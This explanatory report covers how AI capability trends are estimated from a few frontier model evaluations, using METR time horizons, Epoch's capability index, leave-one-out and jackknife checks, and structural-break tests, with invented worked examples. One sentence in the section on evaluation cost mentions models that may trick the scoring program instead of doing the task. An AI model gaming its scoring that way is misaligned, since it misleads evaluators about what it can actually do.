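# Inferring AI capability trends from a small number of frontier model evaluations

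## How capability trends are measured, and why so few models stand behind them

AI developers release new models every few weeks, and a handful of organisations test the strongest ones to estimate how fast the technology is improving. They give each model a score, plot the scores against release dates and fit a line. People usually mean the slope of this line when they talk about the pace of AI progress. The organisations normally fit it only to frontier models, meaning those at or near the best measured performance when released, and seldom have more than twenty of them to plot.

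In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, fitted a trend to the length of hacking tasks that models could complete. By May, two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had landed far above that trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It was unclear whether they were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. Understanding why AISI could not tell requires knowing how the scores and the trend line are produced.

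### The time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model can be expected to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

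METR first pays software engineers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do the tasks, and records how long they take. The human baseline for a task is the time a skilled person took to complete it, or the geometric mean of the times if several people succeeded. If nobody tried the task or nobody succeeded, researchers estimate the time instead. The model then attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

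That leaves a cloud of success rates, high for short tasks and low for long ones. METR puts a logistic curve through it, separately for each model:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−b(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time for the task. METR chooses h and b to make the observed passes and failures as likely as possible. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The value of b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Equivalently, the odds of success are (h/t) to the power b. With h at 120 minutes and b at 1, a one-hour task has odds of 2 to 1 and a four-hour task has odds of 1 to 2.

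The same curve also gives the 80% horizon. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so (h/t)^b = 4 and t = h × (1/4)^(1/b). For the model with h at 120 minutes and b at 1, that is 30 minutes, and if b were 0.6, it would be 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to values of b between about 0.8 and 1.

The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same fitted curve, so results at one end of the range of task lengths can change the estimate at the other. METR showed this in March 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was then estimated at about 12 hours. The model had failed a few very short tasks, and such failures flatten the curve. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the curve became steeper. The 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were strictly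 better than the real ones, and the 80% horizon almost doubled.

Even at its 50% horizon, a model can have very different chances of success on tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. So it matters a good deal which tasks of that length are in the suite.

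### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), doesn't use human completion times. Epoch AI, a research organisation, computes a single score for each model from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Most models have results on only some of the benchmarks, and the benchmarks vary in difficulty, so a plain average would be misleading. Epoch instead estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. The expected score is a logistic function of a(C − D), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model that does well on hard benchmarks gets a high C even if nobody ran it on the easy ones. The scale is set by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so progress is measured in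 points per year, and a score 10% higher doesn't mean a model is 10% more capable. Because Epoch estimates everything together, new results can change the scores of old models. Kwa and colleagues avoided this by basing difficulty on how long tasks take humans, but their method requires data on those times. The order of models on the ECI is probably more reliable than the distances between them, because the distances depend on the assumed shape of the curve.

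### From scores to a rate

If horizons double at regular intervals, their logarithms lie on a straight line when plotted against release date. The doubling time is how long the fitted horizon of frontier models takes to double. With base-2 logarithms, it is one divided by the line's slope.

Four models released in 2025 illustrate how a doubling time is calculated. METR (2026) gave 50% horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 121 for o3, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. The last three models came out 51, 164 and 273 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their horizons were 1.01, 1.83 and 2.42 doublings above its horizon. A least-squares line fitted to all four points, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at zero, rises 0.0083 doublings a day, a doubling time of about 120 days.

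That figure is much less certain than it looks. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. Replacing the 320-minute estimate with the low end changes the doubling time from the same four-point fit to 192 days, and replacing it with the high end changes it to 81. These two fits somewhat overstate the uncertainty, because the errors in different models' estimates are correlated. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for models, so a sample that happens to be easy raises every model's estimated horizon. For that reason, Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope than in any particular model's horizon. Their trend line, from 2019 to early 2025, had a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.

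### Three readings of a sharp rise

Suppose horizons have been doubling every four months, the last model's horizon was 5 hours, and a new model arrives four months later. The trend predicts a horizon of 10 hours for the new model, but its measured horizon is 20 hours.

It may be that nothing unusual happened and the measurement is off, through luck in the runs or tasks that suited this model. It may be a one-off jump, a rise in level after which progress continues at the old rate. Or it may be a change of slope, a lasting change in the rate itself, here to a doubling every two months. All three fit the 20-hour result equally well. They part ways only afterwards:

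| Reading of the 20-hour result | Next model, four months later | The one after, eight months later |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 20 hours | 40 hours |
| One-off jump | 40 hours | 80 hours |
| Change of slope | 80 hours | 320 hours |

In the first row, the next model does not improve on the measured 20 hours and falls back to the old trend line. In the second, the gap to the old line stays at a factor of two. In the third, the gap keeps growing, to a factor of four and then eight.

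Predictions for the next model differ by only a factor of two between neighbouring readings. METR estimates that the choice of tasks alone often creates uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction. One follow-up model will therefore often not show which reading is right, but a second separates a jump from a change of slope much better. The first row also assumes that the error affects only one model. If the long tasks in the suite are easier than their human times suggest, the next model will benefit too, and it will sit above the old line just as it would after a real jump. Only other tasks, or better timings of the same ones, can expose that kind of error.

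The readings can also be true together, since a trend can shift in level and change in slope at once. One of the candidate fits in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allows for this by using two separate lines.

The distinction matters more for forecasts than the size of the rise does. Kwa and colleagues gave an example using o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. At that pace, a horizon of one working month (167 hours) is eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would slip by 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would slip by 4.8 years. They also noted that part of the growth since 2024 may have been a one-time gain from training models to carry out long sequences of actions, which would slow once developers had made the easy improvements.

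### Why there are so few points

These fits usually include a model only if it scored higher than every model released before it. This makes sense for tracking the best available model, since the release of a small, cheap model isn't evidence that the frontier has stalled. But it excludes most of the data. Epoch AI's September 2026 file has scores for well over a hundred models. The line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, is fitted to 13 of them, and the line for the earlier kind of model is fitted to 10. The rule also makes a model whose score was too high by luck more likely to be included, and later models must then beat that inflated score to be included themselves.

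Evaluations are also slow and expensive. To measure one time horizon, METR launches about 1,000 runs. These could in theory finish in a day, but the process typically takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and reviewers have to check runs in which the model may have tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task. Collecting human baselines costs even more. The 2025 paper used over 800, which took 2,529 hours in total.

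Limited access further reduces the number of models measured. Outside evaluators need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release, and developers withdraw old models from service. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it re-measured only 14 of the 33 models it had covered before. Some were no longer available, some would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and some had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend. Eleven of the 14 had set records. METR does not promise to cover every new model. In May 2026, its tracker listed no time horizon for GPT-5.5, one of the two models that had broken AISI's trend.

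Even the remaining points provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Of Epoch's 13 record-setting reasoning models, ten come from OpenAI, including o3 and o3-pro, which score less than half a point apart, and GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which are even closer. Methods also spread between companies. Epoch notes that several changes arrived within the same few months of 2024: more computation while the model answers, heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) late in development, and written-out reasoning. A run of high scores after that date may reflect one change in method that many developers adopted, so treating each model as an independent sample would be a mistake.

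### Which models, which tasks, how long for a human

Three kinds of uncertainty enter a fitted trend, and a check on one of them does nothing for the others.

The choice of models is the most visible source of uncertainty. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in their trend for 2024 and 2025 because it was based on only seven frontier models. With so few points, a single unusual release can change the slope of the fitted line, and adding more tasks would not fix this. The natural check is to refit the line with each model left out in turn, or on random resamples of the models.

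The tasks are also a sample, and changing them can shift the trend considerably even when the models stay largely the same. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Excluding the roughly 15% of tasks that are public lowers Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from almost 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of a small group of machine-learning research tasks on which the model did very well. METR accounts for this sampling uncertainty with a bootstrap, refitting the curve many times on data resampled first by family of similar tasks, then by task within each family, then by attempt. Kwa and colleagues' interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time comes from such a procedure, so it includes uncertainty from the sampling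 of tasks and attempts, but not from the choice of models or errors in the human completion times.

Those times are the third source. Kwa and colleagues report baseline coverage for 169 tasks, of which 148 had human baselines and 21 had only researchers' estimates. A baseline also depends on who does the task. On a few real repair jobs from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One job took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. To test for errors in task length, Kwa and colleagues multiplied every task's duration by a random factor drawn from the spread of the measured times and refitted the trend, repeating this 10,000 times.

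Random factors of this sort tend to cancel across many tasks, so the test offers little protection against errors that all go in the same direction. Some of these errors don't affect the trend. If every task took half its labelled time, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. But an error confined to the longest tasks can bend the end of the trend line up or down even if the pace of progress hasn't changed. It shifts the horizons of the newest models and leaves those of older models almost unchanged, since older models fail those tasks anyway.

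## Leaving one model out: a worked example with eight models

The choice of models is easier to check than the tasks or their human times, because the check needs no new measurements. An analyst removes one model, refits the line, puts the model back and repeats this for each of the others. This procedure, called leave-one-out analysis, shows whether a doubling time depends on any single release. AISI reported that its doubling time for cyber tasks stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was removed, and Epoch AI used leave-one-out refits to see how firmly its data favoured one curve over another. Because only one model is removed at a time, the range can be narrow even when the result depends heavily on two models together.

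### Six models on a steady trend

The following data are invented. Six frontier models come out three months apart, and their 50% horizons grow from 4 to 24 minutes. Two more models follow in month 18. The second column of the table gives each horizon as a base-2 logarithm of minutes, so an increase of 1 means the horizon has doubled. The last two columns give the doubling time, in months, estimated without the model in that row.

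| Release month | Log2 horizon | Horizon in minutes | Doubling time without it, first six models | Doubling time without it, all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 4 | 6.3 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 6 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 2.9 | 7 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| 9 | 3.6 | 12 | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| 12 | 3.9 | 15 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| 15 | 4.6 | 24 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 18 | 6.9 | 119 | – | 4.2 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 137 | – | 4.3 |

The least-squares line through the first six models rises 0.1648 doublings a month, which is a doubling time of 6.1 months. Dropping any one of the six leaves the doubling time between 5.8 and 6.4 months.

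The refit without the month-15 model is short enough to do by hand. The remaining release months average 6, and the log horizons average 3.02. The slope is the sum of each month's difference from 6 times its log horizon, divided by the sum of the squared differences. The numerator is (−6 × 2.0) + (−3 × 2.7) + (0 × 2.9) + (3 × 3.6) + (6 × 3.9) = 14.1, and the denominator is 36 + 9 + 0 + 9 + 36 = 90. The new slope is 0.1567, or a doubling every 6.4 months.

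A shortcut gives the same answer without refitting:

new slope = old slope − (x − mean x)e / (Sxx(1 − h))

Here x is the release month of the omitted model, and mean x is the average release month of all the models, including the omitted one. The residual, e, is the model's log horizon minus the value of the original line in that month. Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of all the release months from their mean, which is 157.5 for the six models. The last symbol, h, is the model's leverage:

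h = 1/n + (x − mean x)²/Sxx

where n is the number of models. Leverage measures how strongly a point pulls the line towards itself. If the model's log horizon rose by 1, the line would rise by h at that date. For the month-15 model, h is 1/6 + 7.5²/157.5 = 0.52, and its residual is 0.081. The new slope is 0.1648 − (7.5 × 0.081)/(157.5 × 0.476) = 0.1567, as before.

Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, similarly write the approximate influence of a data point as a leverage-like term times a residual. A model changes the slope a lot only if it is both far from the middle of the period and off the line. Leverage here depends only on release date, so the newest model, which people most want to interpret, always has high leverage and is among the models on which the slope depends most.

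### Two models far above the line

The two models from month 18 have horizons of about two hours. Extending the six-model line to that month gives a log horizon of 5.0, or 32 minutes. This prediction is uncertain because single models scatter around the line (with a standard deviation of 0.135) and because the line itself is less certain further from the data. The half-width of the 95% prediction band is 2.78 × 0.135 × √(1 + 1/6 + 10.5²/157.5), or about 0.5. The factor 2.78 is the usual multiplier for a line fitted to six points, and 10.5 is the number of months from the mean release date to month 18. The band runs from about 23 to 46 minutes, and both new models are far above it.

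A line through all eight models has a doubling time of 3.8 months. Dropping any one model gives between 3.5 and 4.3 months, so the speed-up doesn't depend on any single model. It does depend on the two new models together, because dropping both returns the doubling time to 6.1 months. Dropping any of the other 27 possible pairs gives at most 4.4 months.

Statisticians call this masking. When the higher of the two models is dropped, the other, in month 18, still pulls up the end of the line. Its leverage rises from 0.32 to 0.46 because it is now the only model that late. Dropping the higher model lowers the slope by 0.030 doublings a month. Dropping the other as well lowers it by a further 0.067, three times as much as dropping only that other model. The two single-model effects add up to only a little over half of the joint effect.

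Masking can be much worse than this. Huang and colleagues proved that as two neighbouring points move further out together, the sum of their separate effects on the slope approaches zero, while their joint effect generally does not. They also simulated 1,000 points with a slope of about −1 and a distant cluster of ten more. The line fitted to all of them had a slope of 0.52. Removing the ten changed it to −0.99, but methods that ranked points by their individual effects picked some of the wrong points and missed the change of sign.

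The eight models also show the opposite problem, known as swamping, in which unusual points make ordinary ones look unusual. The model from month 15 is almost exactly on the six-model line, but after the two new models tilt the line, that model lies 0.89 below it, the largest residual of all eight. An analyst who looked for the worst-fitting model would pick the wrong one. *An algorithm-based multiple detection influence measure for high dimensional regression using expectile* (Barry and colleagues, 2021) warns that a more aggressive search for masked points may flag many ordinary ones as outliers. It also describes an older remedy, which is to delete points in groups and look for a clean subset to judge the rest against.

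That is a hard computation in large data sets. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) calculates that checking every set of four among 400 observations would take over 33 years at one second per analysis. A common shortcut removes the most influential point, refits and repeats. It works for the eight models and passed all of Huang and colleagues' tests, but it can fail. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives an example with only five points in which the most influential single point does not belong to the most influential set of three, so the shortcut goes wrong at its first step. Eight models have only 28 pairs and 56 triples, so there is no reason not to try them all.

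### What it means that two models carry the result

Broderick and colleagues found that the results of some well-known economics studies depended on a tiny share of the data. In a study of small loans in Mexico, a single observation out of 16,500 determined whether the estimated effect on household profit was positive or negative. Standard errors did not reveal this sensitivity, because it depends on the size of the effect relative to the noise in the data, and that noise does not shrink as the sample grows.

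Their thresholds don't suit capability trends, because their concern was results that change when less than 1% of the data is removed, and two models out of eight are a quarter of the sample. Also, if the pace of progress changed recently, only the newest models contain any information about the change, so removing them brings back the old doubling time whether or not the change was real. The return to 6.1 months therefore shows that the claim of a speed-up depends on those two measurements, but it isn't evidence against the claim.

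The statistical literature mostly treats influential points this way. Broderick and colleagues suggest keeping results that fail their check but treating them as less likely to hold in somewhat different populations. Konrad and Kuschnig note that an influential set may reveal contaminated data or a real scientific signal, and that telling these apart takes knowledge of the subject. *Influence Analysis with Panel Data* (2023), which measures the influence of units in pairs, also cautions that an influential unit may be valid. The sensible next step for two surprising models is probably to test them on other tasks.

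### Forecasts from the same eight models

The eight-model doubling time of 3.8 months is a poor basis for a forecast because it doesn't match any of the explanations for the two high scores. If those scores reflect measurement error or a one-off jump, the horizon is still doubling every 6.1 months. If the slope changed after month 15, the horizon has since been doubling about every 1.2 months, five times the earlier slope.

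These readings give very different horizons for month 24. If the trend returns to the old line, the horizon is about 64 minutes. If there was a one-off jump, the horizon grows at the old pace from the average of the two new models and reaches 4.2 hours. If the slope changed, extending the line from the old trend's value in month 15 through the average of the new models in month 18 gives 66 hours.

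The data are evidence against the first of these, unless the two new models share an error, but they can't distinguish between the other two. Suppose an analyst adds one term to the old line, either a step that raises every model after month 15 by the same amount or a bend that makes the line steeper from month 15 onwards. Both later models came out in month 18, so either term can be set to make the curve pass through their average. The two fitted curves then have the same residual for each of the eight models, so no statistical test on these data can show which is the better description.

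A single later model could distinguish the step from the bend. For month 21, the step predicts a horizon of 3 hours and the bend predicts 12. With scatter as small as in this example, the 95% prediction bands don't overlap. Real horizon estimates are less precise. With METR's factor-of-two uncertainty from the choice of tasks, the two predicted ranges meet at 6 hours, so a model with a measured horizon of 6 hours would be consistent with both.

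### Why the range is not a confidence interval

A leave-one-out range shows how much the fit changes when one model is removed. It doesn't measure how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth, and it is usually too narrow to use as a confidence interval. Any two refits share all but one of their models, so their estimates are much more alike than estimates from separate sets of models would be.

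The jackknife turns the same refits into a standard error by correcting for this overlap:

standard error = √( ((n − 1)/n) × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)² )

where bᵢ is the slope without model i and b̄ is the average of these slopes. For the first six models the standard error is 0.011 doublings a month. Two standard errors either side of the slope correspond to doubling times between 5.3 and 7.0 months, against a leave-one-out range of 5.8 to 6.4. For all eight it is 0.046, which gives 2.8 to 5.9 months instead of 3.5 to 4.3. These are rough intervals with so few points, and they treat the models as independent.

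A bootstrap over models draws eight models at random from the eight, with repeats allowed, and refits the line to each draw, repeating this thousands of times. It shows dependence on a pair of models better than single deletions do. About 10% of draws, or (6/8)⁸, contain neither of the new models, and those draws give doubling times of around six months, so the 95% interval extends past six months. However, a typical draw contains only about five different models, which makes the interval unstable. This bootstrap also measures a different uncertainty from METR's, which keeps the list of models fixed.

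None of these checks can detect an error that all the models share. Suppose the human times are increasingly overestimated as tasks get longer, so that every log horizon in the table is too high by a fifth. The true doubling time of the first six models would then be 7.3 months, but the leave-one-out range would still be 5.8 to 6.4. The jackknife and the bootstrap over models would be just as misleading, because all of these methods take the measured horizons as given.

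Leaving out groups of models can reveal dependence that leaving out one model at a time misses. If the same developer had built both of the new models, a refit without that developer would have given 6.1 months with no search through pairs. The same applies to models that share a base model or a training method. The analyst should choose the groups beforehand, based on what might cause models to err or improve together. Often there are too few groups for this to work well. For example, leaving OpenAI out of Epoch's line for reasoning models would leave only three points.

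Leaving out a family of tasks, unlike leaving out a model, keeps every model in the fit but changes their scores. The analyst removes, say, all the machine-learning research tasks, re-estimates every model's horizon from the remaining tasks, and refits the trend. This can reveal that both new models' positions depend on the same few tasks, though it can't reveal an error that affects every family.

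### Formal tests for a break

In 1960, the economist Gregory Chow published what is now the best-known test of whether a relationship changed at a particular date. An analyst splits the data at a date fixed in advance, fits each part separately and checks whether this reduces the squared errors by more than chance would. Chow's split-sample test can't be run on the eight models with a break after month 15, because two models from the same month don't determine a slope.

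Chow's predictive-failure test needs only the old line, and checks whether the new observations are further from it than its scatter allows. The sum of squared residuals is 0.073 for the six-model line and 2.98 for the eight-model line. The increase, divided by the two added models, is 1.45. Dividing that by the variance of the scatter around the old line, 0.018, gives an F statistic of about 80. A value of 6.9 would be enough to reject a single line at the 5% level. If the test's assumptions hold, an F statistic this large would arise by chance about 6 times in 10,000.

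One of those assumptions is that nobody used the data to choose the break date. Hansen (1992) illustrates the problem with the oil shock of 1974, which economists "know" to have slowed growth because a slowdown followed it. They cannot pick the date for that reason and then use the ordinary test to check whether growth slowed then. The same applies to anyone who sees two models far above a trend and then tests for a break just before them.

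Searching for the best breakpoint inflates significance because each additional date is another chance for noise to look like a break. If there were no break, an analyst who tried five dates would have a 23% chance of at least one test passing the 5% threshold, assuming the tests were independent. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but it is still above 5%. The usual tables don't correct for this. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) explains that the standard theory doesn't apply because the break date exists only if there was a break. It derives the distribution of the test statistics when the date is unknown.

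The resulting thresholds are much higher. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, gives an example with about 50 years of quarterly US growth data and a model with seven parameters. The 1% threshold for the largest statistic over all candidate dates is 26.7, compared with 18.5 for a known date. The largest statistic in his data was 27, which has a p-value of 0.008 under a large-sample approximation. When he instead simulated data with no break and repeated the whole search on each simulated series, the p-value rose to 0.106. Most of the apparent significance therefore came from the approximation, even with some 200 observations.

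Capability trends are harder to test for two reasons. Andrews's thresholds assume that the explanatory variable has no trend, but here that variable is the release date. Hansen also recommends ignoring candidate dates in the first and last 15% of the sample, because estimates from a few observations at either end are misleading, but the break people want to know about is usually at the end. McCracken, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, found in simulations that tests for a shift in level near the ends of a sample sometimes need large samples to have reasonable power.

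The predictive-failure result for the eight models would remain significant even if someone had tried five dates, since multiplying its p-value by five gives 0.003. The test's other assumptions are more of a concern. Andrews (2003) notes in *End-of-Sample Instability Tests* that Chow's test for a few late observations requires independent, normally distributed errors, even in large samples. Two models that attempted the same long tasks probably don't have independent errors. If those tasks were too easy for their stated length, that one mistake would count twice in the F statistic.

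Andrews designed a test that doesn't require normally distributed errors and works with as few as one new observation. It measures how badly the trend misses the new observations, then repeats the measurement for every earlier run of the same number of consecutive observations. The p-value is the share of earlier misses that were at least as large. With two new models and six earlier ones, there are only five earlier runs of two, so the p-value can move only in steps of 20 percentage points. Steps of 5 points would require 21 earlier models, which is more than most capability trends contain.

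## The speed-up of 2024: a change of slope that later models confirmed

Frontier models began to improve faster sometime in 2024. Researchers first suspected this based on six models, and can now check it against the models released in 2025 and 2026.

### Six models in March 2025

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) cautiously suggested a speed-up in 2024 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the first version of METR's time-horizon paper. They estimated that time horizons had doubled every 212 days since 2019, and o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lay above that trend. The gap remained when they changed the method, for example by giving partial credit for unfinished tasks, but they found it hard to distinguish from noise. They had little confidence in the trend for 2024 and 2025, which was then based on only six models.

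The answer also depended on the starting year. Models released from 2023 onwards, measured only on tasks of a minute or more, gave a doubling time of 191 days, close to the long-run figure. Models from 2024 alone gave about 104 days. Kwa and colleagues had only two models from 2023, so they knew little about the pace just before the supposed change. They therefore wrote 66 tasks that take people less than a minute, which let them measure GPT-2 and GPT-3 and extend the trend back to 2019. Adding the older models made the long-run doubling time more certain, but it couldn't show whether the newest models had permanently left the trend.

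Whether the slope had changed mattered a great deal for forecasts. On the long-run trend, Kwa and colleagues expected AI to reach a horizon of one working month around late 2029. On the 2024–2025 trend, half of the probability for that date fell in 2027 and early 2028.

METR measured several more models before it enlarged its task suite in January 2026. The table below compares their horizons, as Epoch AI lists them, with two predictions that start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56-minute horizon in February 2025. The first uses the long-run doubling time of 212 days, which would apply if the high scores of 2024 had been a one-off jump. The second uses the 104-day doubling time from the 2024 models, which would apply if the slope had changed.

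| Model | Release | Predicted after a one-off jump | Predicted after a change of slope | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 66 min | 79 min | 91 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 96 min | 167 min | 137 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 135 min | 335 min | 162 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 137 min | 346 min | 289 min |

All four models beat the slower prediction, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did so only narrowly. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 109 to 1,225 minutes, which includes both predictions. So the 2025 horizons made a lasting change more likely but did not establish it, and they suggested a somewhat slower pace than the 2024 models alone had.

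*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January 2026 update, treats the shorter doubling times in that update as confirmation of a previously speculative claim. But it forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets and they can no longer scale it up so quickly. In the comments, one reader thought the 80% horizons looked more like a one-off jump, rising rapidly up to o3 and then growing at the earlier pace from a higher level. The 50% horizons showed no clear slowdown after o3.

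### A line with one bend

The ECI also shows a speed-up in 2024. Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had the highest score when they were released. It then fitted two straight lines joined at a breakpoint. It tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint, leaving out the first and last tenth of the date range, and the date with the smallest squared errors was 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, a slope ratio of 1.85. The same method applied to METR's horizons gave a smaller acceleration, 40%, and a later breakpoint, October 2024.

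A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more parameters to adjust, so Epoch AI compared the two with AIC and BIC, standard scores that penalise extra parameters and on which lower is better. The bent line lowered AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. The drop in BIC corresponds to a Bayes factor of 5.7, so someone who began with even odds between the two lines would become about 85% confident in the bent one. This is decent evidence but far from overwhelming. The Bayes factor may also overstate the evidence a little, because the calculation counts the break date as one ordinary parameter even though the analysts had searched for the best date.

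The result held up fairly well on resampled data. The bent line had a better AIC than the straight line in 90% of 2,000 resamples, and a better BIC in about 80%. The 90% intervals were 6 to 11 points a year for the slope before the break, 13 to 18 for the slope after it, and 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two. Progress had probably sped up, but the new rate may have been anywhere from about a third faster than the old one to about three times as fast.

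This comparison included only a straight line and a line with a bend. Epoch AI acknowledged that it had not tested a smooth exponential curve. If progress had been speeding up gradually all along, the line with a bend would still have fit the data better than the straight line, but the bend would not have marked any particular event.

### Four metrics and four ways of choosing the points

In April 2026 Epoch AI published a broader comparison, with four metrics. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon. The third was an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, using the same kind of statistical model as the ECI. The fourth was a similar index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no external tools.

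For each metric, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, because the choice of points can create or hide an acceleration.

The first dataset keeps only record-setting models. This rule favours lucky scores and gives the most weight to periods when many models set records. The imbalance is severe in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, where GPT-4 set a record in March 2023 that no model broke for 352 days. Nine non-reasoning models then set records within a year.

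A second dataset contains the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and leaves out minor variants. Inclusion no longer depends on a model's score, so a lucky result can't get a model into the dataset. Leaving out variants also prevents a company from giving its own results more weight by releasing several versions of the same model.

The other two datasets have one value per day instead of one per model, so a year with few releases counts as much as a year with many. In the simpler one, each day's value is the best score available that day. The frontier then looks like a staircase that rises only when a release sets a record, and this shape can make frequent releases look like faster progress.

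Suppose a company's best internal model improves steadily by 10 points a year. If the company releases a model once a year, the public frontier is on average 5 points behind the internal one. If it starts releasing a model every three months, the average lag falls to 1.25 points. During the change, the public frontier gains an extra 3.75 points even though the company's research is no faster.

To avoid this, the last dataset replaces the steps with straight lines from one record to the next. In the example, these lines rise by 10 points a year whether the company releases four models or one. Epoch AI found that its main conclusions held in all four datasets, so a faster release schedule does not explain them.

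### Eight curves and a forecasting test

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each dataset. They range from steady progress to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date:

| Curve | What it assumes about progress |
|---|---|
| Global linear | The rate is constant |
| Reasoning split | Reasoning and non-reasoning models follow two separate straight lines |
| Piecewise linear | The rate is constant or changes once, whichever BIC favours |
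| Log-augmented linear | The rate rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | The rate rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | The rate grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | The rate grows without limit as a fixed date approaches |

Because METR's horizons enter as logarithms, an exponential curve would mean that their doubling time keeps shrinking.

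Because the curves differed so much in flexibility, Epoch AI tested them on data that had not been used to fit them, using a method called expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the earliest part of a dataset, with at least four or five points, and used it to predict the later scores. Then it added the next observation, refitted every curve and predicted again, repeating this until the data ran out. This resembles real forecasting, in which an analyst uses past data to predict the next few months.

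The size of the prediction errors depends on how far ahead the curve predicts. Epoch AI calculated errors for the next observation alone and for all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, but it had chosen six months as its main horizon beforehand. An analyst who chose the horizon after seeing the results could pick one that favoured a preferred curve. Six months is long enough for a real forecast and still leaves some data to check it against.

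With so few points, one unusual model could still determine which curve had the lowest error. So for each dataset, Epoch AI took the curve with the lowest average error at six months and repeated the comparison with each observation left out in turn. For the daily datasets, it left out successive blocks covering a tenth of the data, since removing one day changes almost nothing. Its set of best-performing curves included the overall winner and any curve that beat it in at least 5% of these trials.

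The 5% threshold is deliberately lenient and has a different meaning from the 5% of a significance test. In a dataset of 20 models or fewer, each omission is at least 5% of the trials, so another curve qualifies if leaving out just one model puts it first. Epoch AI describes the rule as a rough guide to which curves are close to the best.

### What fitted best

The ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best across the three measures. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. On this description, 2024 brought both a one-off jump and a steeper slope.

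The exact shape of the speed-up is less certain. On each metric, several accelerating curves fit about as well as the two straight lines, so Epoch AI declined to name a precise growth rate. The two lines imply that progress continues at its new, constant rate, while an exponential or hyperbolic curve implies that it keeps getting faster. These forecasts differ little over six months but diverge quickly after that.

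Cross-validation also doesn't correct for the fact that analysts thought of separating reasoning models from the rest after seeing those models score well, much as economists chose to look for a break in 1974 after seeing the data. Results from models released after the split became standard practice are therefore more convincing than a close fit to the models it was based on.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, where a single straight line predicted best. The difference may be real, because developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on tasks with so few attempts and no tools. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models, so a moderate change of slope would be easy to miss.

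### Why the date is so uncertain

The date of the speed-up is uncertain. When Epoch AI repeated its search for a breakpoint on resampled ECI data, 90% of the results fell between 17 March 2023 and 19 August 2024, a 17-month range that begins three days after the release of GPT-4. METR's time horizons gave a breakpoint in October 2024, after that range ends.

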